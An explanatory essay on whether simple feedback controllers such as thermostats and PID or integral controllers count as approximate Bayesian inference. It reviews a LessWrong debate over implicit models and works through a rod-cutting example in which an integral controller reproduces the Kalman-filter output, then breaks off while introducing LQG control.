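# Must a control system compute Bayes' rule for its behaviour to count as approximate Bayesian inference?

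## Feedback control, Bayes' rule and three meanings of "explicit"

Control theory is the branch of engineering that deals with keeping a quantity, such as a room's temperature or a car's speed, near a desired value. Bayesian inference uses probability theory to revise beliefs in the light of evidence. Engineers often combine the two, but the simplest and most common controllers contain no probabilities. These controllers still cope with influences that nobody measured or foresaw, and so with uncertainty, which is what Bayesian methods are designed to handle. This raises the question of whether such a controller can count as approximating Bayesian inference, or whether a system must carry out the Bayesian calculation to count.

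### How a feedback controller works

A feedback controller compares a sensed value with a target value (the reference) and acts to reduce the difference (the error). A disturbance is any outside influence that pushes the controlled value away from the reference. For example, a room thermostat might turn the heating on when its sensor falls below 20 degrees and off when the sensor rises above 21. Between those temperatures, the heating stays on or off as it was. On a cold day, the room repeatedly warms to 21 and cools to 20. Sunshine through the window makes the cooling phases longer and an open door makes them shorter, but the thermostat can't detect either one and responds only to the temperature at its sensor. If a nearby candle keeps the sensor 5 degrees warmer than the rest of the room, the sensor still cycles between 20 and 21 while the rest of the room falls to between 15 and 16.

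Åström and Murray (2008), in *Feedback Systems*, a textbook of control engineering, trace the cycling to overreaction: a tiny change in the error swings the heater across its full range. Proportional control avoids this by making the correction proportional to the error:

output = c × (r − p)

Here r is the reference, p is the perception (the sensed value) and c is a constant called the gain. A cruise control built on this rule opens the throttle in proportion to how far the car's speed is below the set speed.

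To work out what the rule achieves, one also needs an equation for the thing under control. A very simple one is

dp/dt = k × output + d

where dp/dt is the rate at which the sensed value changes, k measures how strongly the output acts on it, and d is the disturbance. Let k = 1, c = 4 and d = 2, with d constant, and let the reference be 20 and the starting value 18. The error is then 2, the output is 8, and p begins to rise at 10 units per unit of time. As p climbs, the output shrinks. Putting the first equation into the second gives

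dp/dt = 4 × (20 − p) + 2 = 4 × (20.5 − p)

so p heads for 20.5, and its distance from 20.5 decays exponentially at rate 4. After a quarter of a time unit about 37 per cent of that distance is left, and after one whole unit less than 2 per cent. An error of 0.5 remains for good.

An error remains because the output would be zero at exactly 20, leaving nothing to oppose the disturbance. p therefore drifts upwards until the output reaches −2 and cancels the disturbance. Åström and Murray explain that a proportional controller produces output only when there is an error, so some error must remain if holding the value steady takes any output. The leftover error is d divided by k × c, so doubling the gain to 8 would halve it to 0.25, but no finite gain would remove it.

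The controller's rule does not include the disturbance d. If d changed from 2 to −2, the same rule would bring p to rest at 19.5 without adjustment. Yet the output at rest is always equal and opposite to the disturbance, so an observer who knew k and could see only the output could work out how large the disturbance was. Some engineers hold that a device of this kind contains no model of anything, while others disagree, and this example offers some support for both views.

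Removing the leftover error requires memory. In integral control, the output is a running sum of past errors multiplied by a gain. If the controller settles, the error must be zero, because any other constant error would keep changing the sum and therefore the output. But it may not settle. In the example above, integral control alone would make p oscillate around 20 forever, and a proportional term is also needed to damp the oscillation. With both terms, p comes to rest at exactly 20, and the integral term holds the value −2, which is the disturbance with its sign reversed. A PID controller adds a term for the error's rate of change. Åström and Murray describe this term as a prediction, in the limited sense that it extends the error's present trend a short way along a straight line. They say that engineers solve more than 95 per cent of industrial control problems with PID control, though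 many of the controllers omit the predictive term.

A controller can also measure disturbances before they take effect and cancel them in advance, which engineers call feedforward. This needs a good model of the process, since otherwise the correction may be the wrong size or come at the wrong moment. Feedback can do without the model because it responds to errors after they appear.

### Bayes' rule and the Gaussian estimate

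Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after data D have come in:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the data. P(D | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. P(H | D) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the data. The divisor P(D) only makes the posteriors of all the rival hypotheses add up to one.

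The textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* introduces Bayes' rule with two urns of green and yellow marbles. An experimenter picks urn A with probability 0.4 or urn B with probability 0.6, out of sight, and draws a marble. Before the draw, the odds on A are 2 to 3. If a green marble is three times as probable from A as from B, drawing one multiplies those odds by 3, the likelihood ratio. The odds become 2 to 1, so the posterior probability of A is two thirds. The log of the posterior odds is the log of the prior odds plus the log of the likelihood ratio, so a device that can add can apply Bayes' rule in this form.

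For a quantity that varies continuously, such as a temperature, a belief is a curve spread over the possible values. The convenient case is the Gaussian or bell-shaped curve, which has just two parameters, its mean and its variance. Say that a person's prior for the temperature of a room has mean 20 and variance 4, so that errors of about 2 degrees would be no surprise. A thermometer whose noise also has variance 4 reads 24. The posterior mean is a weighted average of the two numbers, and the weight on the reading is

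prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance) = 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.5

which puts the posterior mean at 22. For the variance, the tutorial *Bayesian Learning with Gaussians* gives the rule that reciprocals add. One quarter plus one quarter is one half, so the posterior variance is 2. The new belief is tighter than either the prior or the reading would justify alone.

The average can take another form. As the study guide *INFSCI 2595 · Week 5* sets out, averaging the prior mean with the data is algebraically the same as adjusting the prior mean by a fraction of the discrepancy:

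new estimate = old estimate + gain × (reading − old estimate)

With the numbers above, this is 20 + 0.5 × (24 − 20) = 22. The Kalman filter makes a correction of this form at each new reading. It is the exact Bayesian method for tracking a changing quantity when the dynamics are linear and the noise is Gaussian.

Like output = c × (r − p), the estimator's rule multiplies the difference between two numbers by a gain and uses the product as a correction. But the controller's correction changes the temperature of the room, while the estimator's changes only the estimate. The 20 in the controller's rule is the temperature the heating is meant to bring about, whereas in the estimator's rule it is the temperature somebody expected to find. The shared formula therefore does not by itself make a thermostat an estimator.

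The two gains are also set differently. An engineer chooses c = 4 because it gives a fast enough response without too much oscillation, whereas the 0.5 follows from the two variances and has to change when they do. If the thermometer were worse, with a noise variance of 12, the gain would be 0.25, the estimate 21 and the posterior variance 3. Even with the original thermometer, a second reading of the same unchanged temperature should get a gain of only one third, because the first reading has reduced the variance of the belief from 4 to 2. The proportional rule keeps c at 4 however good the sensor is. A fixed gain can therefore be exactly right for one combination of uncertainties and wrong for another, which is a large part of why it is hard to say whether a simple controller "approximates" Bayesian inference.

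### What "explicit" can mean

People who disagree about whether a system must perform this arithmetic often have different things in mind when they speak of performing it explicitly.

In ordinary speech, explicit reasoning is conscious. Someone who hears the facts about the two urns, works out two thirds on paper and can say how is reasoning explicitly with probabilities. (Psychologists also apply the word to tasks. *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* contrasts problems that give people the probabilities explicitly with problems in which they must learn them from experience. That difference lies in the information on offer, and a person with every probability in front of them may still guess.)

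But consciousness is a poor criterion for machines, and a narrower, more mechanical meaning suits them better. In this sense, a system performs explicit inference if it has separate internal quantities for the prior and the likelihood and combines them by Bayes' rule, whether or not anybody is aware of it. The same textbook describes a model neuron that meets this definition. The neuron has to discriminate between two states of the world, A and B, using spikes from two other cells. One cell fires faster in A than in B, and the other does the reverse, with the same two rates. The neuron's resting voltage equals the log of the prior odds. The strength of each incoming connection equals the log of the ratio between that cell's firing rates in the two states, so each spike adds or subtracts a fixed amount of evidence. The voltage at any moment is then the log of the posterior odds.

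Suppose the rates differ by a factor of two and the prior odds on A are again 2 to 3. The voltage starts at about −0.41. Three spikes from the first cell and one from the second raise it by 2 × 0.69, to about 0.98, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73 for A. None of this is conscious, but the prior and the likelihoods are in different physical places, and an intervention on the resting voltage would change only the prior.

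The textbook acknowledges that there is little direct evidence for such matched pairs of cells in real brains, and then describes a version of the model that uses a large, varied population of cells instead. In recordings from monkeys that judged the direction of moving dots, the firing rates of neurons in a region of the parietal cortex rose more steeply when the motion was clearer, as expected of cells that accumulate evidence. This fits the model, but it does not show that the cells represent a prior as a separate quantity.

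The loosest meaning requires only that something inside the system can be decoded as a probability. A device could meet this requirement by looking up each thermometer reading in a printed table and returning the number next to it, where each number is halfway between 20 and the reading. For a reading of 24, the device returns 22, which an observer can decode as a Gaussian belief with mean 22 and variance 2. Beliefs decoded this way match the Bayesian posterior for every reading in the table. But the device is far from explicit in the mechanical sense, because it has no quantity for the prior or the noise and does not combine anything.

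The table behaves as an explicit Bayesian with that prior and that noise would. This is an as-if description, meaning that it covers what a system does and leaves open how the system does it. Such a description can be accurate under one set of conditions and fail under another. If the season changes so that the appropriate prior mean is 10, a system that stores its prior separately needs one new number to return 17 for a reading of 24, while the table keeps returning 22 until somebody reprints it.

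From here on, unless otherwise stated, "explicit inference" means inference in the mechanical sense, with separate quantities for the prior and the likelihood. The question is then whether a control system must perform explicit inference for its behaviour to count as approximate Bayesian inference.

If "explicit" meant conscious, the answer would be no, because the model neuron applies Bayes' rule exactly and nobody supposes that it is aware of doing so. Under the mechanical meaning, the answer is debatable. The table matches the Bayesian answer without carrying out the Bayesian steps, so the dispute is over how much such a match counts towards approximate Bayesian inference, and over how wide a range of conditions it must hold.

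The loose meaning has the opposite problem, because almost anything might satisfy it. An observer could decode the proportional controller's output of −2 as a belief that the disturbance is probably about 2, but the observer would have to supply the variance, since the controller has none. A decoding reveals less about the device when the observer is allowed to supply more.

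## The dispute over whether a thermostat has an implicit model

The question arose in an argument on LessWrong, an online forum about human reasoning. Some members held that anything that succeeds in the world does so because of Bayesian inference somewhere. One member offered the thermostat as a counterexample, and members then argued about whether a thermostat has a model of its surroundings.

### Yudkowsky's claim about truth-finding

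Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, set out the Bayesian side in *Searching for Bayes-Structure* (2008). His argument uses mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X), the entropy of X, is the uncertainty about X in bits. H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows Y. Suppose a room's temperature is equally likely to lie in any of eight one-degree bands. Three yes-or-no questions, each halving the options, identify the band, so the uncertainty is 3 bits. A thermometer that always shows the right band removes all of this uncertainty, so it has 3 bits of mutual information with the temperature band. A switch that only separates the four colder bands from the four warmer ones has 1 bit, and a thermometer stuck at one reading has none.

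Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has no mutual information with some part of its environment at one time and 10 bits later. He argues that the mind must have encountered evidence in between, since evidence in the Bayesian sense is mutual information, and must have processed at least some of it in the right direction. Otherwise it would have created mutual information from nothing. He regards that as a breach of the second law of thermodynamics, because someone who knew the positions and speeds of a gas's molecules could turn its heat into work. He concludes that any part of a cognitive process that helps to find truth must have some Bayesian structure, "even if this Bayesian structure is only apparent in the context of surrounding processes". The converse does not hold, because a reasoner with a bad enough prior can follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still believe falsehoods.

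The premise is sound, but it is too weak to support the conclusion. Two independent things stay independent unless something connects them, so a mind can't come to match the world without some causal link to it. But a footprint in mud has high mutual information with the shoe that made it, and few people would describe the mud as processing evidence. Either the mud counts, in which case "Bayesian structure" means little more than physical contact, or the argument needs a further premise about what minds do with evidence, which thermodynamics doesn't supply. Yudkowsky himself warns that somebody who knows that a form of cognition is Bayesian, but not how, has "nothing but a password".

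### Kennaway's counterexamples

Richard Kennaway, a forum member with a mathematical background, replied in two posts in 2009. People on the forum had come to present Bayesian reasoning as the essence of all successful action, not just of finding the truth, and he thought any thermostat refuted this. A thermostat keeps a room within a narrow range of temperatures, yet on his account it has no model of the room or itself, no priors and no utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes), and it makes no predictions. He challenged readers to explain its success in Bayesian terms or say why no such explanation exists.

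He asked them to imagine a prisoner doing the thermostat's job from inside a sealed cell. The cell has a knob and a dial with a needle and a mark. The prisoner turns the knob by a fixed rule that depends only on where the needle is relative to the mark. The needle stays near the mark, although the prisoner never finds out what it measures or what the knob does.

In the second post, Kennaway accepted that engineers can build controllers that contain models, measure disturbances and make predictions, but he denied that control requires any of this. He also rejected the fallback claim that simple controllers have implicit models, writing that in this context "implicit" is indistinguishable from "not", and that one might as well call a hammer a model of a nail. He held that none of the proportional rule's parts, its gain, reference and perception, is a model of anything. He added that these controllers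 behave no differently when they fail. When the outside air is hotter than the reference, a heating thermostat keeps applying its rule, and nothing in it registers that the room is too warm.

Kennaway also described a tracking task that anyone can try. A mark drifts left and right on a screen, and a person uses the mouse to keep it close to a stationary mark. The moving mark's position is the sum of the mouse position and a slowly varying disturbance, which the program generates but never displays. Kennaway put the typical correlation between mouse and disturbance at about −0.99, and scored −0.987 himself while writing the post. Yet the correlation between the mouse and the moving mark's position, which the person can see, is close to zero.

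Kennaway offered these as typical figures for a demonstration, not as the results of a controlled study, but they are what control theory predicts. If the mark hardly moves, the mouse position must be nearly equal and opposite to the disturbance. The near-zero correlation would follow if the person moves the mouse at a speed proportional to the error. This is integral control, in which the mouse position is a running sum of past errors. Over a long run, a quantity that fluctuates within limits has no correlation with its own current rate of change, so the mouse position has no correlation with the current error, even though the sight of the mark drives every movement of the mouse. Kennaway concluded that psychologists who correlate stimuli with responses can easily miss a control system, and the example supports this. But it doesn't show that the person acts without information about the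 disturbance, because the history of the mark and the mouse together contains that information.

Kennaway's other example was a simulated walking robot, based on the ideas of William Powers, a control engineer who argued that all behaviour serves to keep perceptions at their reference values. The robot stands up, walks over uneven ground and finds food by comparing the scent at its two antennae. The six-legged version runs on 44 proportional controllers. The robot withstands a simulated wind, although it has no wind sensor and no variable in its control program represents the wind's force. Kennaway noticed that people who watched it go round the side of a hill to reach food thought it had planned the route, although it had no information about the terrain ahead. He did credit it with one model, of its own geometry, because it calculates the positions of its feet from its joint angles and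 limb lengths.

The simulated robot shows that model-free control can work for more than trivial tasks. It is weaker evidence about animals, because a simulation can show that a method works without showing that any animal uses it. Kennaway suspected that brains consist entirely of control systems, but he said that how much those systems rely on models is an empirical question.

### Models as mutual information

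The commenter SilasBarta replied with a definition under which a controller has a model of its environment, explicit or implicit, if and only if the two have mutual information. This means that someone who can refer to the controller can describe the environment in a shorter message. A thermostat with its sensor meets the definition because the sensor's reading helps describe the room. SilasBarta then restated Kennaway's discovery as showing that a controller can work without having mutual information with all of its environment.

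*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) later gave a formal definition similar to SilasBarta's "shorter message". It defines K(W) as the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the world W, and K(W | R) as the length when the program can also consult the regulator R. The regulator contains an internal model of the world if K(W | R) is smaller than K(W), apart from a small technical allowance. This definition has the advantage of applying to individual objects without needing a probability distribution. The paper makes clear that a regulator can meet the condition without containing a working copy of the world.

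Kennaway answered that this is a different concept from what people normally mean by a model. He used the word for a set of internal quantities that relate to one another as the corresponding external quantities do. He cited several textbooks on model-based control in which the controller's diagram has a block labelled "model", designed to respond to inputs as the real process does. SilasBarta objected that real models are imperfect, so requiring a strict one-to-one match would exclude nearly all of them. SilasBarta also argued that even a computer model of an aircraft predicts nothing until a person interprets it.

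Models can be imperfect, but that doesn't show that mutual information is enough to make something a model. A definition can allow a rough match and still require several parts that affect one another roughly as their counterparts do. A single temperature reading has no such parts, unlike an aircraft model.

SilasBarta's broad definition of a model leaves out control, so a thermometer has a model because it has mutual information with the room. In the eight-band example, it has 3 bits, more than the 1 bit of a thermostat's switch. Kennaway was willing to call the bimetallic strip in a thermostat, which bends as it warms, a trivial model of the temperature with one variable and no structure. But a thermometer may have the same strip, and it controls nothing. He argued that the thermostat succeeds because of the rule that turns the heating on below one temperature and off above another, and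 that this rule isn't a model of anything.

The same problem appears if an electrician swaps the thermostat's contacts, so that the heating comes on when the room is warm. For any given spread of room temperatures, the switch distinguishes warm from cold as well as before, so the mutual information is unchanged. But the thermostat now drives the room away from the reference temperature. Control depends on which action goes with which state, which mutual information does not measure.

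Information does limit control, however. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* explains a result that Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published in 2004. They compared the entropy reduction achievable by blind policies, which act without observing, and sighted policies, which observe first. A sighted policy can exceed the largest reduction that any blind policy could achieve from any starting conditions, but by no more than the mutual information between its action and the initial state of the environment. Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off and has a button that toggles it. Pressing the button always, never or at random leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Someone who looks first and presses only if the lamp is on will always leave it off. This removes 1 bit of uncertainty, which equals the mutual information between the action and the lamp's initial state.

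But someone who presses only if the lamp is off removes the same 1 bit and leaves the lamp on. The theorem limits how much a policy can reduce uncertainty about the lamp's state, but doesn't determine which state the lamp ends up in. As *How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment?* points out, the theorem also covers only a single time step and treats entropy reduction as the only goal.

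Some of the mutual information in a feedback loop comes from good control. If the mouse and the disturbance in the tracking task both vary as Gaussians, their mutual information is −½ × log₂(1 − correlation²), which is about 2.6 bits for Kennaway's own score. By SilasBarta's definition, the position of Kennaway's hand contained a model of a disturbance he couldn't see, but it came to contain that model because he was keeping the mark still. Integral control gives SilasBarta a better case, since its running sum comes to store the size of the disturbance, while a simple on-off thermostat stores no such quantity.

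### The designer's evidence and evolution's

Other commenters looked for the Bayesian reasoning in the controller's history. A thermostat's designer has to know that heating warms a room, and therefore that it should come on when the room is cold. A cruise control's designer has to choose gains that suit the engine. One commenter compared the device to a person who blindly follows good instructions and succeeds because of the reasoning behind them. The commenter added that rational people often repeat an earlier decision in a familiar situation without working it out again, and that this doesn't make them irrational. The same commenter had helped to teach sailing and watched beginners learn what gain to use. At first they move the tiller too little and stay off course, or too much and overshoot, and they improve as they see how the boat responds.

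Kennaway agreed with nearly all of this history but denied that it describes how the device operates. He wrote that a controller exists because somebody reasoned, but that its operation is "screened off" from that reasoning once it is installed. The term comes from probability theory and means here that someone with a complete description of the device could not better predict what it will do next by also knowing its history.

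A commenter called i77 brought up the Smith predictor, a controller for processes with long delays that runs a simulated copy of the process to predict the delayed response. i77 argued that if a sophisticated controller uses a model to adjust itself, an engineer who tunes a PID controller by hand is doing the same job from outside and should count as part of the system. Kennaway accepted that the Smith predictor contains a model and that the engineer has one, but not that the PID controller acquires a model from the engineer.

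The same argument applies to organisms, with evolution in place of the designer. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, one reader observed that natural selection can be seen as Bayesian inference, with gene frequencies as probabilities and fitness as the likelihood. Suppose that 40 per cent of a population carries a gene and that carriers leave three times as many offspring as the rest. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers goes from 2:3 to 2:1, so two thirds of the next generation carry the gene. The arithmetic is the same as for the two urns, but it holds exactly only in the simplest models of selection, in which offspring copy their parents and chance plays no part. Kennaway wrote that he would be "entirely unsurprised" by Bayesian analyses of evolution, but that an evolved organism does not work the way evolution does.

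Kennaway is right about how a controller runs. A thermostat that came together by accident would regulate a room just as well as an identical one from a factory. The history of controllers instead explains why so many of the existing ones work when most possible arrangements of the same parts would control nothing. The sailing instructor eventually agreed to drop the disputed words and defended only this claim about history. Kennaway did not dispute it, but he repeated that the reasons for a controller's design are not found inside the controller.

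The appeal to history also makes a version of Yudkowsky's claim defensible, through his clause about surrounding processes. But the Bayesian structure then belongs to the engineer and the thermostat together, and only the thermostat stays in the room. If a new owner fits a much more powerful heater, the thermostat can't revise its own settings as the engineer could. In a later discussion, one participant noted that the same thermostat works in many different rooms, which suggests that it contains little information about any one of them. Another replied that it does so because temperature changes slowly and smoothly in most rooms, and that the same kind of controller can oscillate or leave a permanent error when the process is less well behaved.

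### Behaving as a user of the model would

A different commenter defended the phrase "implicit model" in a modest sense, as a model that another system could consult and end up acting exactly as the device does. This helps with finding faults in someone else's device, because one can work out which assumptions would make its design correct and then look for the false one. Another reader recalled that the cruise control in their mother's old van worked badly on steep descents. Controlling only the throttle works on roads where easing off slows the car enough, but not on steep hills.

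An implicit model in this sense is an as-if description, and it doesn't contradict Kennaway's account of the parts. He could reply that the model belongs to the person looking for the fault. He said much the same about the proportional rule, calling the equation his model of the controller rather than the controller's model of anything.

The description also leaves much undetermined. For example, the proportional controller with k = 1 and c = 4 suits a rising reference with a matching disturbance just as well as a constant reference with no disturbance. If the reference rises steadily at 2 units per unit of time and nothing disturbs the sensed value, the sensed value ends up trailing the reference by 0.5. If a disturbance also pushes the sensed value up at 2 units per unit of time, the lag disappears. The lag in the first case therefore does not show that the controller implicitly assumes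 a constant reference. A commenter who worked through this example described the implicit prediction as a relation between the reference and the disturbance, namely that on average the reference will change by as much as the disturbance would move the sensed value. To say what the controller assumes about disturbances alone, one must first specify how the reference behaves and how errors are penalized.

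Another respondent wrote that nobody sensible claims people must decide by doing Bayesian calculations. The reasonable claim, according to the respondent, is that their decisions should come as close as possible to those of an ideal reasoner with the same information. People could do this without the calculations, just as fielders catch balls without solving the equations of flight. Kennaway answered that one can write down a control rule for catching, add the physics of the ball and compare the result with real fielders. He wanted to see a Bayesian do the same for a PID controller.

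The commenter responded with a sketch, and admitted that it left out the actual analysis. An engineer who couldn't compute the full Bayesian answer in real time might look for an approximation that takes less computation and arrive at the PID rule. The engineer would also want to monitor some quantity that stays near zero while the assumptions hold and drifts from zero when they fail. A plain thermostat has no such monitor, so it behaves the same way when it is failing.

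A commenter also made a mathematical argument that when the dynamics are linear, the noise Gaussian and the costs quadratic, certain linear controllers are already Bayes-optimal, so even an explicit Bayesian could not do better on average. Kennaway did not directly rebut this in his posts. In the second post, he deferred the subject until he had digested material that a commenter called Steve_Rayhawk had pointed him to. Meanwhile, he remarked that "Bayes!" is a mysterious answer unless someone backs it up with mathematics for the specific case. This demand is reasonable, and a valid proof would meet it for the controllers it covers. Kennaway later commented that he had looked for Bayesian analyses of control and found nothing substantial. He knew of Bayesian tools inside control theory, such as the Kalman filter, but wanted an account of control itself in Bayesian terms.

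### Words and facts

Another commenter, Vladimir_Nesov, thought the posts had gone wrong at the start by leaving "model" undefined. He wrote that even a rock is a model of the universe under some interpretation, and asked what anyone would expect to observe differently if they accepted Kennaway's claim. One reader answered that he no longer expected to find a computer inside every mechanism that behaves in a complex way. Another thought a competent engineer could open a device and see whether it was running a model, and suggested checking whether separate things outside the device had separate counterparts inside it. Kennaway restated his definition, looked at a sample of earlier uses of "model" on the forum, and found that nearly all of them fit it.

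The various properties do come apart in actual devices:

| Device | Has mutual information with the temperature | Has parts that mirror the heating process | Holds the temperature near the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer | Yes | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Yes |
| Thermostat with its contacts swapped | Yes | No | No |
| Heating controller with a Smith predictor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
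| Building simulation fed by a thermometer, with no heater attached | Yes | Yes | No |

SilasBarta and Kennaway could have agreed on every entry and still argued over whether "model" should refer to the property in the first column or the second. SilasBarta came close to admitting this, accepting that people overestimate how much of its environment a controller has to model and calling the rest of the disagreement an arbitrary choice of labels. Kennaway thought the choice mattered, because someone who calls both properties "models" may expect to find the second wherever they find the first.

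A later thread discussed the factual question of how much a model would help a controller. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano had called it a fundamental principle of control engineering that a controller benefits from a model of what it controls. Kennaway objected that he couldn't see how a model would help a thermostat do its job any better. The person he was debating agreed that a model isn't essential and described a fanciful thermostat with a camera and a supercomputer. It learns that cocktail glasses mean a party, that guests will heat the room, and that it has no means of cooling. If it kept the room at the reference temperature until the party, the room would then become 10 degrees too warm. Letting the room fall 2 degrees below the reference beforehand would reduce that error to 8 degrees.

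Kennaway objected that this meant controlling worse now, and that a bimetallic strip and a pair of contacts were enough. The plain thermostat's errors, though, are 0 and 10 degrees, while the forecasting one's are 2 and 8. If the penalty for an error is its square, the plain thermostat's total is 0 + 100 = 100 and the forecasting one's is 4 + 64 = 68, so the model reduces the total. If the penalty is the size of the error in degrees, both totals are 10 and forecasting makes no difference.

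## When a controller without probabilities gives exactly the Bayesian output

Kennaway asked for mathematics applied to a specific case, and integral control provides one. In one simple setting, the full Bayesian calculation can be done by hand and yields an integral controller.

### A drifting disturbance and a noisy gauge

Imagine a machine that cuts metal rods one at a time. A gauge measures each rod, and the machine can shift its blade before the next cut. The position of the blade is the output. Tool wear and changes of temperature add a disturbance d, which drifts as a random walk, meaning that from one rod to the next it moves by a random Gaussian step with mean zero and variance q = 1. The gauge adds noise with variance r = 2. (In the proportional rule, r stood for the reference. Here the reference is a length error of zero, and r is the noise variance.) In hundredths of a millimetre,

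length error = output + d

gauge reading = output + d + noise

A Bayesian operator who knows q and r wants to minimise the average squared length error. Before each cut, the operator has a Gaussian belief about d with mean m and variance P. The expected squared error is (output + m)² + P. The choice of output doesn't affect P, so the best output is −m, which cancels the estimated disturbance and leaves an expected squared error of P.

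After the cut, the operator subtracts the output from the gauge reading. This leaves d plus noise, which is a noisy measurement of the disturbance, and the Kalman filter revises the estimate:

new m = m + gain × (reading − output − m), where gain = P / (P + r)

The gain has the same form as the weight on the room thermometer's reading. *A Quantum Kalman Filter-Based PID Controller* (2017) notes how little such a filter has to store, effectively just the previous estimate. The variance follows its own cycle. Each measurement reduces it from P to P × r / (P + r), and the next random step adds q. In the long run the two changes balance:

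P = P × r / (P + r) + q

Multiplying out gives P² − qP − qr = 0. With q = 1 and r = 2, this is P² − P − 2 = 0, and the only positive solution is P = 2. The gain is therefore 2 / (2 + 2) = 0.5.

The probabilities now drop out. Since the output is −m, the expression reading − output − m is simply the reading. In other words, the difference between what the gauge shows and what the operator expected it to show is the sensed error itself. The new estimate is m + 0.5 × reading, and the new output is the negative of that:

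new output = old output − 0.5 × sensed error

Here the sensed error is positive when the rod is too long. A device that follows this rule is a plain integral controller. It has one stored number, one constant, and no variance or prior, but it gives exactly the operator's output for every possible sequence of readings.

Suppose the output starts at 0 and the first three rods read 4, 1 and −1. The controller moves its output to −2, then −2.5, then −2. The Bayesian operator also gets −2.5 for the second output, but with more calculation. After the first rod, the operator expects the next disturbance to be 2, with variance 2. The second rod reads 1 with the output at −2, which gives a measurement of 3 for the disturbance, with noise variance 2. The variances are equal, so the posterior mean is halfway between 2 and 3, at 2.5. At each step, the stored output with its sign reversed is the posterior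 mean of the disturbance. The random steps average zero, so this mean is also the best forecast of the disturbance for the next rod.

The running sum weights the latest measurement of the disturbance by one half, the one before it by a quarter, the one before that by an eighth, and so on. This is an exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA. *Stability analysis of semiconductor manufacturing process with EWMA run-to-run controllers* (2015) describes controllers of this kind used in the semiconductor industry, which estimate the disturbance with an EWMA filter and choose the next action from the estimate. *Kalman-filter control schemes for fringe tracking* (2012) designs a similar controller for an astronomical instrument that combines light from several telescopes. Its filter uses the constant value at which the Kalman gain settles, and adds back the command from two steps earlier to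 work out what the disturbance alone would have done.

### Where the match ends

The constant gain is right only once P has settled, or if the operator's belief before the first rod has variance 2. An operator who starts with no idea of the disturbance gives the first reading a gain of 1, so the estimate equals the reading. The belief then has variance 2, the drift raises it to 3, and the second gain is 3/5 = 0.6. The third gain is about 0.52, and later gains stay close to 0.5. The difference matters when the machine starts far off target. If the disturbance begins near 20, the fixed controller's errors average about 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 on the first four rods. The Bayesian operator who started with no idea of the disturbance makes the same first error, but the later ones average zero.

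A controller could instead follow a printed schedule of gains, which also requires no probabilities. Grubbs' harmonic rule, from the 1950s, is one such schedule for machines that are off target after set-up. It corrects the whole of the first deviation, half of the second, a third of the third, and so on. The Kalman filter gives the same fractions when the operator starts with no knowledge of the set-up error and the disturbance doesn't drift (q = 0). In *A unifying view of some process adjustment methods*, del Castillo, Pan and Colosimo show that one Bayesian formulation, based on the Kalman filter, covers Grubbs' rules and several later methods, including adaptive EWMA controllers.

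The two also differ after a missing measurement. If the gauge skips a rod, the Bayesian operator keeps the same estimate, but the estimate's variance rises from 2 to 3, so the next reading gets a gain of 0.6. Some industrial EWMA controllers also keep their estimate until a new measurement arrives, but a controller with a fixed gain would then give that measurement the usual 0.5.

The most important limit concerns changes in the noise. Suppose the gauge deteriorates until r = 6, and the Bayesian operator knows this. The equation becomes P² − P − 6 = 0, so P = 3 and the best gain is 3/9, or one third. The integral controller keeps its gain of 0.5. Its long-run mean squared error is (gain² × r + q) / (gain × (2 − gain)), which comes to 3.33, about 11 per cent worse than the Bayesian's 3. Other noise levels give the following results, with q = 1 throughout:

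| Noise variance r | Best gain | Mean squared error at the best gain | Mean squared error at gain 0.5 | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | none |
| 6 | 0.33 | 3 | 3.33 | 11% |
| 20 | 0.2 | 5 | 8 | 60% |

The fixed controller therefore loses little accuracy under moderate changes, but its excess error grows without limit as the noise increases. The comparison also depends on what the Bayesian knows. An operator who was certain that r = 2 would keep using a gain of 0.5 and do exactly as badly as the controller, while expecting a mean squared error of 2.

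The integral controller gives the exact Bayesian output when the noise is Gaussian, but it can be a poor approximation when the noise has the same variance and a different shape. Suppose the gauge is perfect except that one reading in fifty, at random, is 10 too high or 10 too low. The noise variance is still 2, and the controller's mean squared error is still 2. After each false reading, it moves the blade 5 units the wrong way. A Bayesian who knew the pattern would recognize nearly all the false readings, because a real jump of 10 would be ten times the typical step. The Bayesian's mean squared error would be about 1.

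Matching some Bayesian or other is easy for an integral controller. In the rod example, any gain between 0 and 1 is the right one for exactly one ratio of drift to noise:

q / r = gain² / (1 − gain)

A gain of 0.5 corresponds to a ratio of one half, and a gain of one third to a ratio of one sixth. A controller with a gain of 1.5 would also settle, overshooting by half of the error each time, but no pair of variances in this set-up would make 1.5 the Bayesian gain. The Bayesian description therefore excludes some working controllers. It suits a particular machine only if the ratio implied by the machine's gain is close to the ratio in its surroundings.

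The gain also does not determine the size of the variances, since it depends only on their ratio. With q = 100 and r = 200, the equation gives P = 200 and the gain is again 0.5. The same controller with the same readings now matches a far less confident Bayesian, whose posterior variance after a reading is 100 instead of 1. The operator is about 95 per cent sure that the disturbance is within 2 units of the estimate in the original problem, but only about 16 per cent sure in the second. The outputs are identical, so an observer who saw only how the controller responds to its readings could recover the posterior mean but not how sure a matching Bayesian would be.

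### Linear-quadratic-Gaussian control

The rod example is a small case of linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. The name lists its assumptions. The dynamics are linear, the cost is quadratic (a sum of squared errors and, usually, squared outputs), and the noise is Gaussian. As Baltieri and Buckley (2020), in *On Kalman-Bucy filters, linear quadratic control and active inference*, set out, an LQG controller has two parts. A Kalman filter, called a Kalman-Bucy filter in continuous time, maintains the mean and covariance of a Gaussian belief about the hidden state of the process. A linear-quadratic regulator then acts on the mean as if it were the true state:

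output = −L × (estimated state − target)

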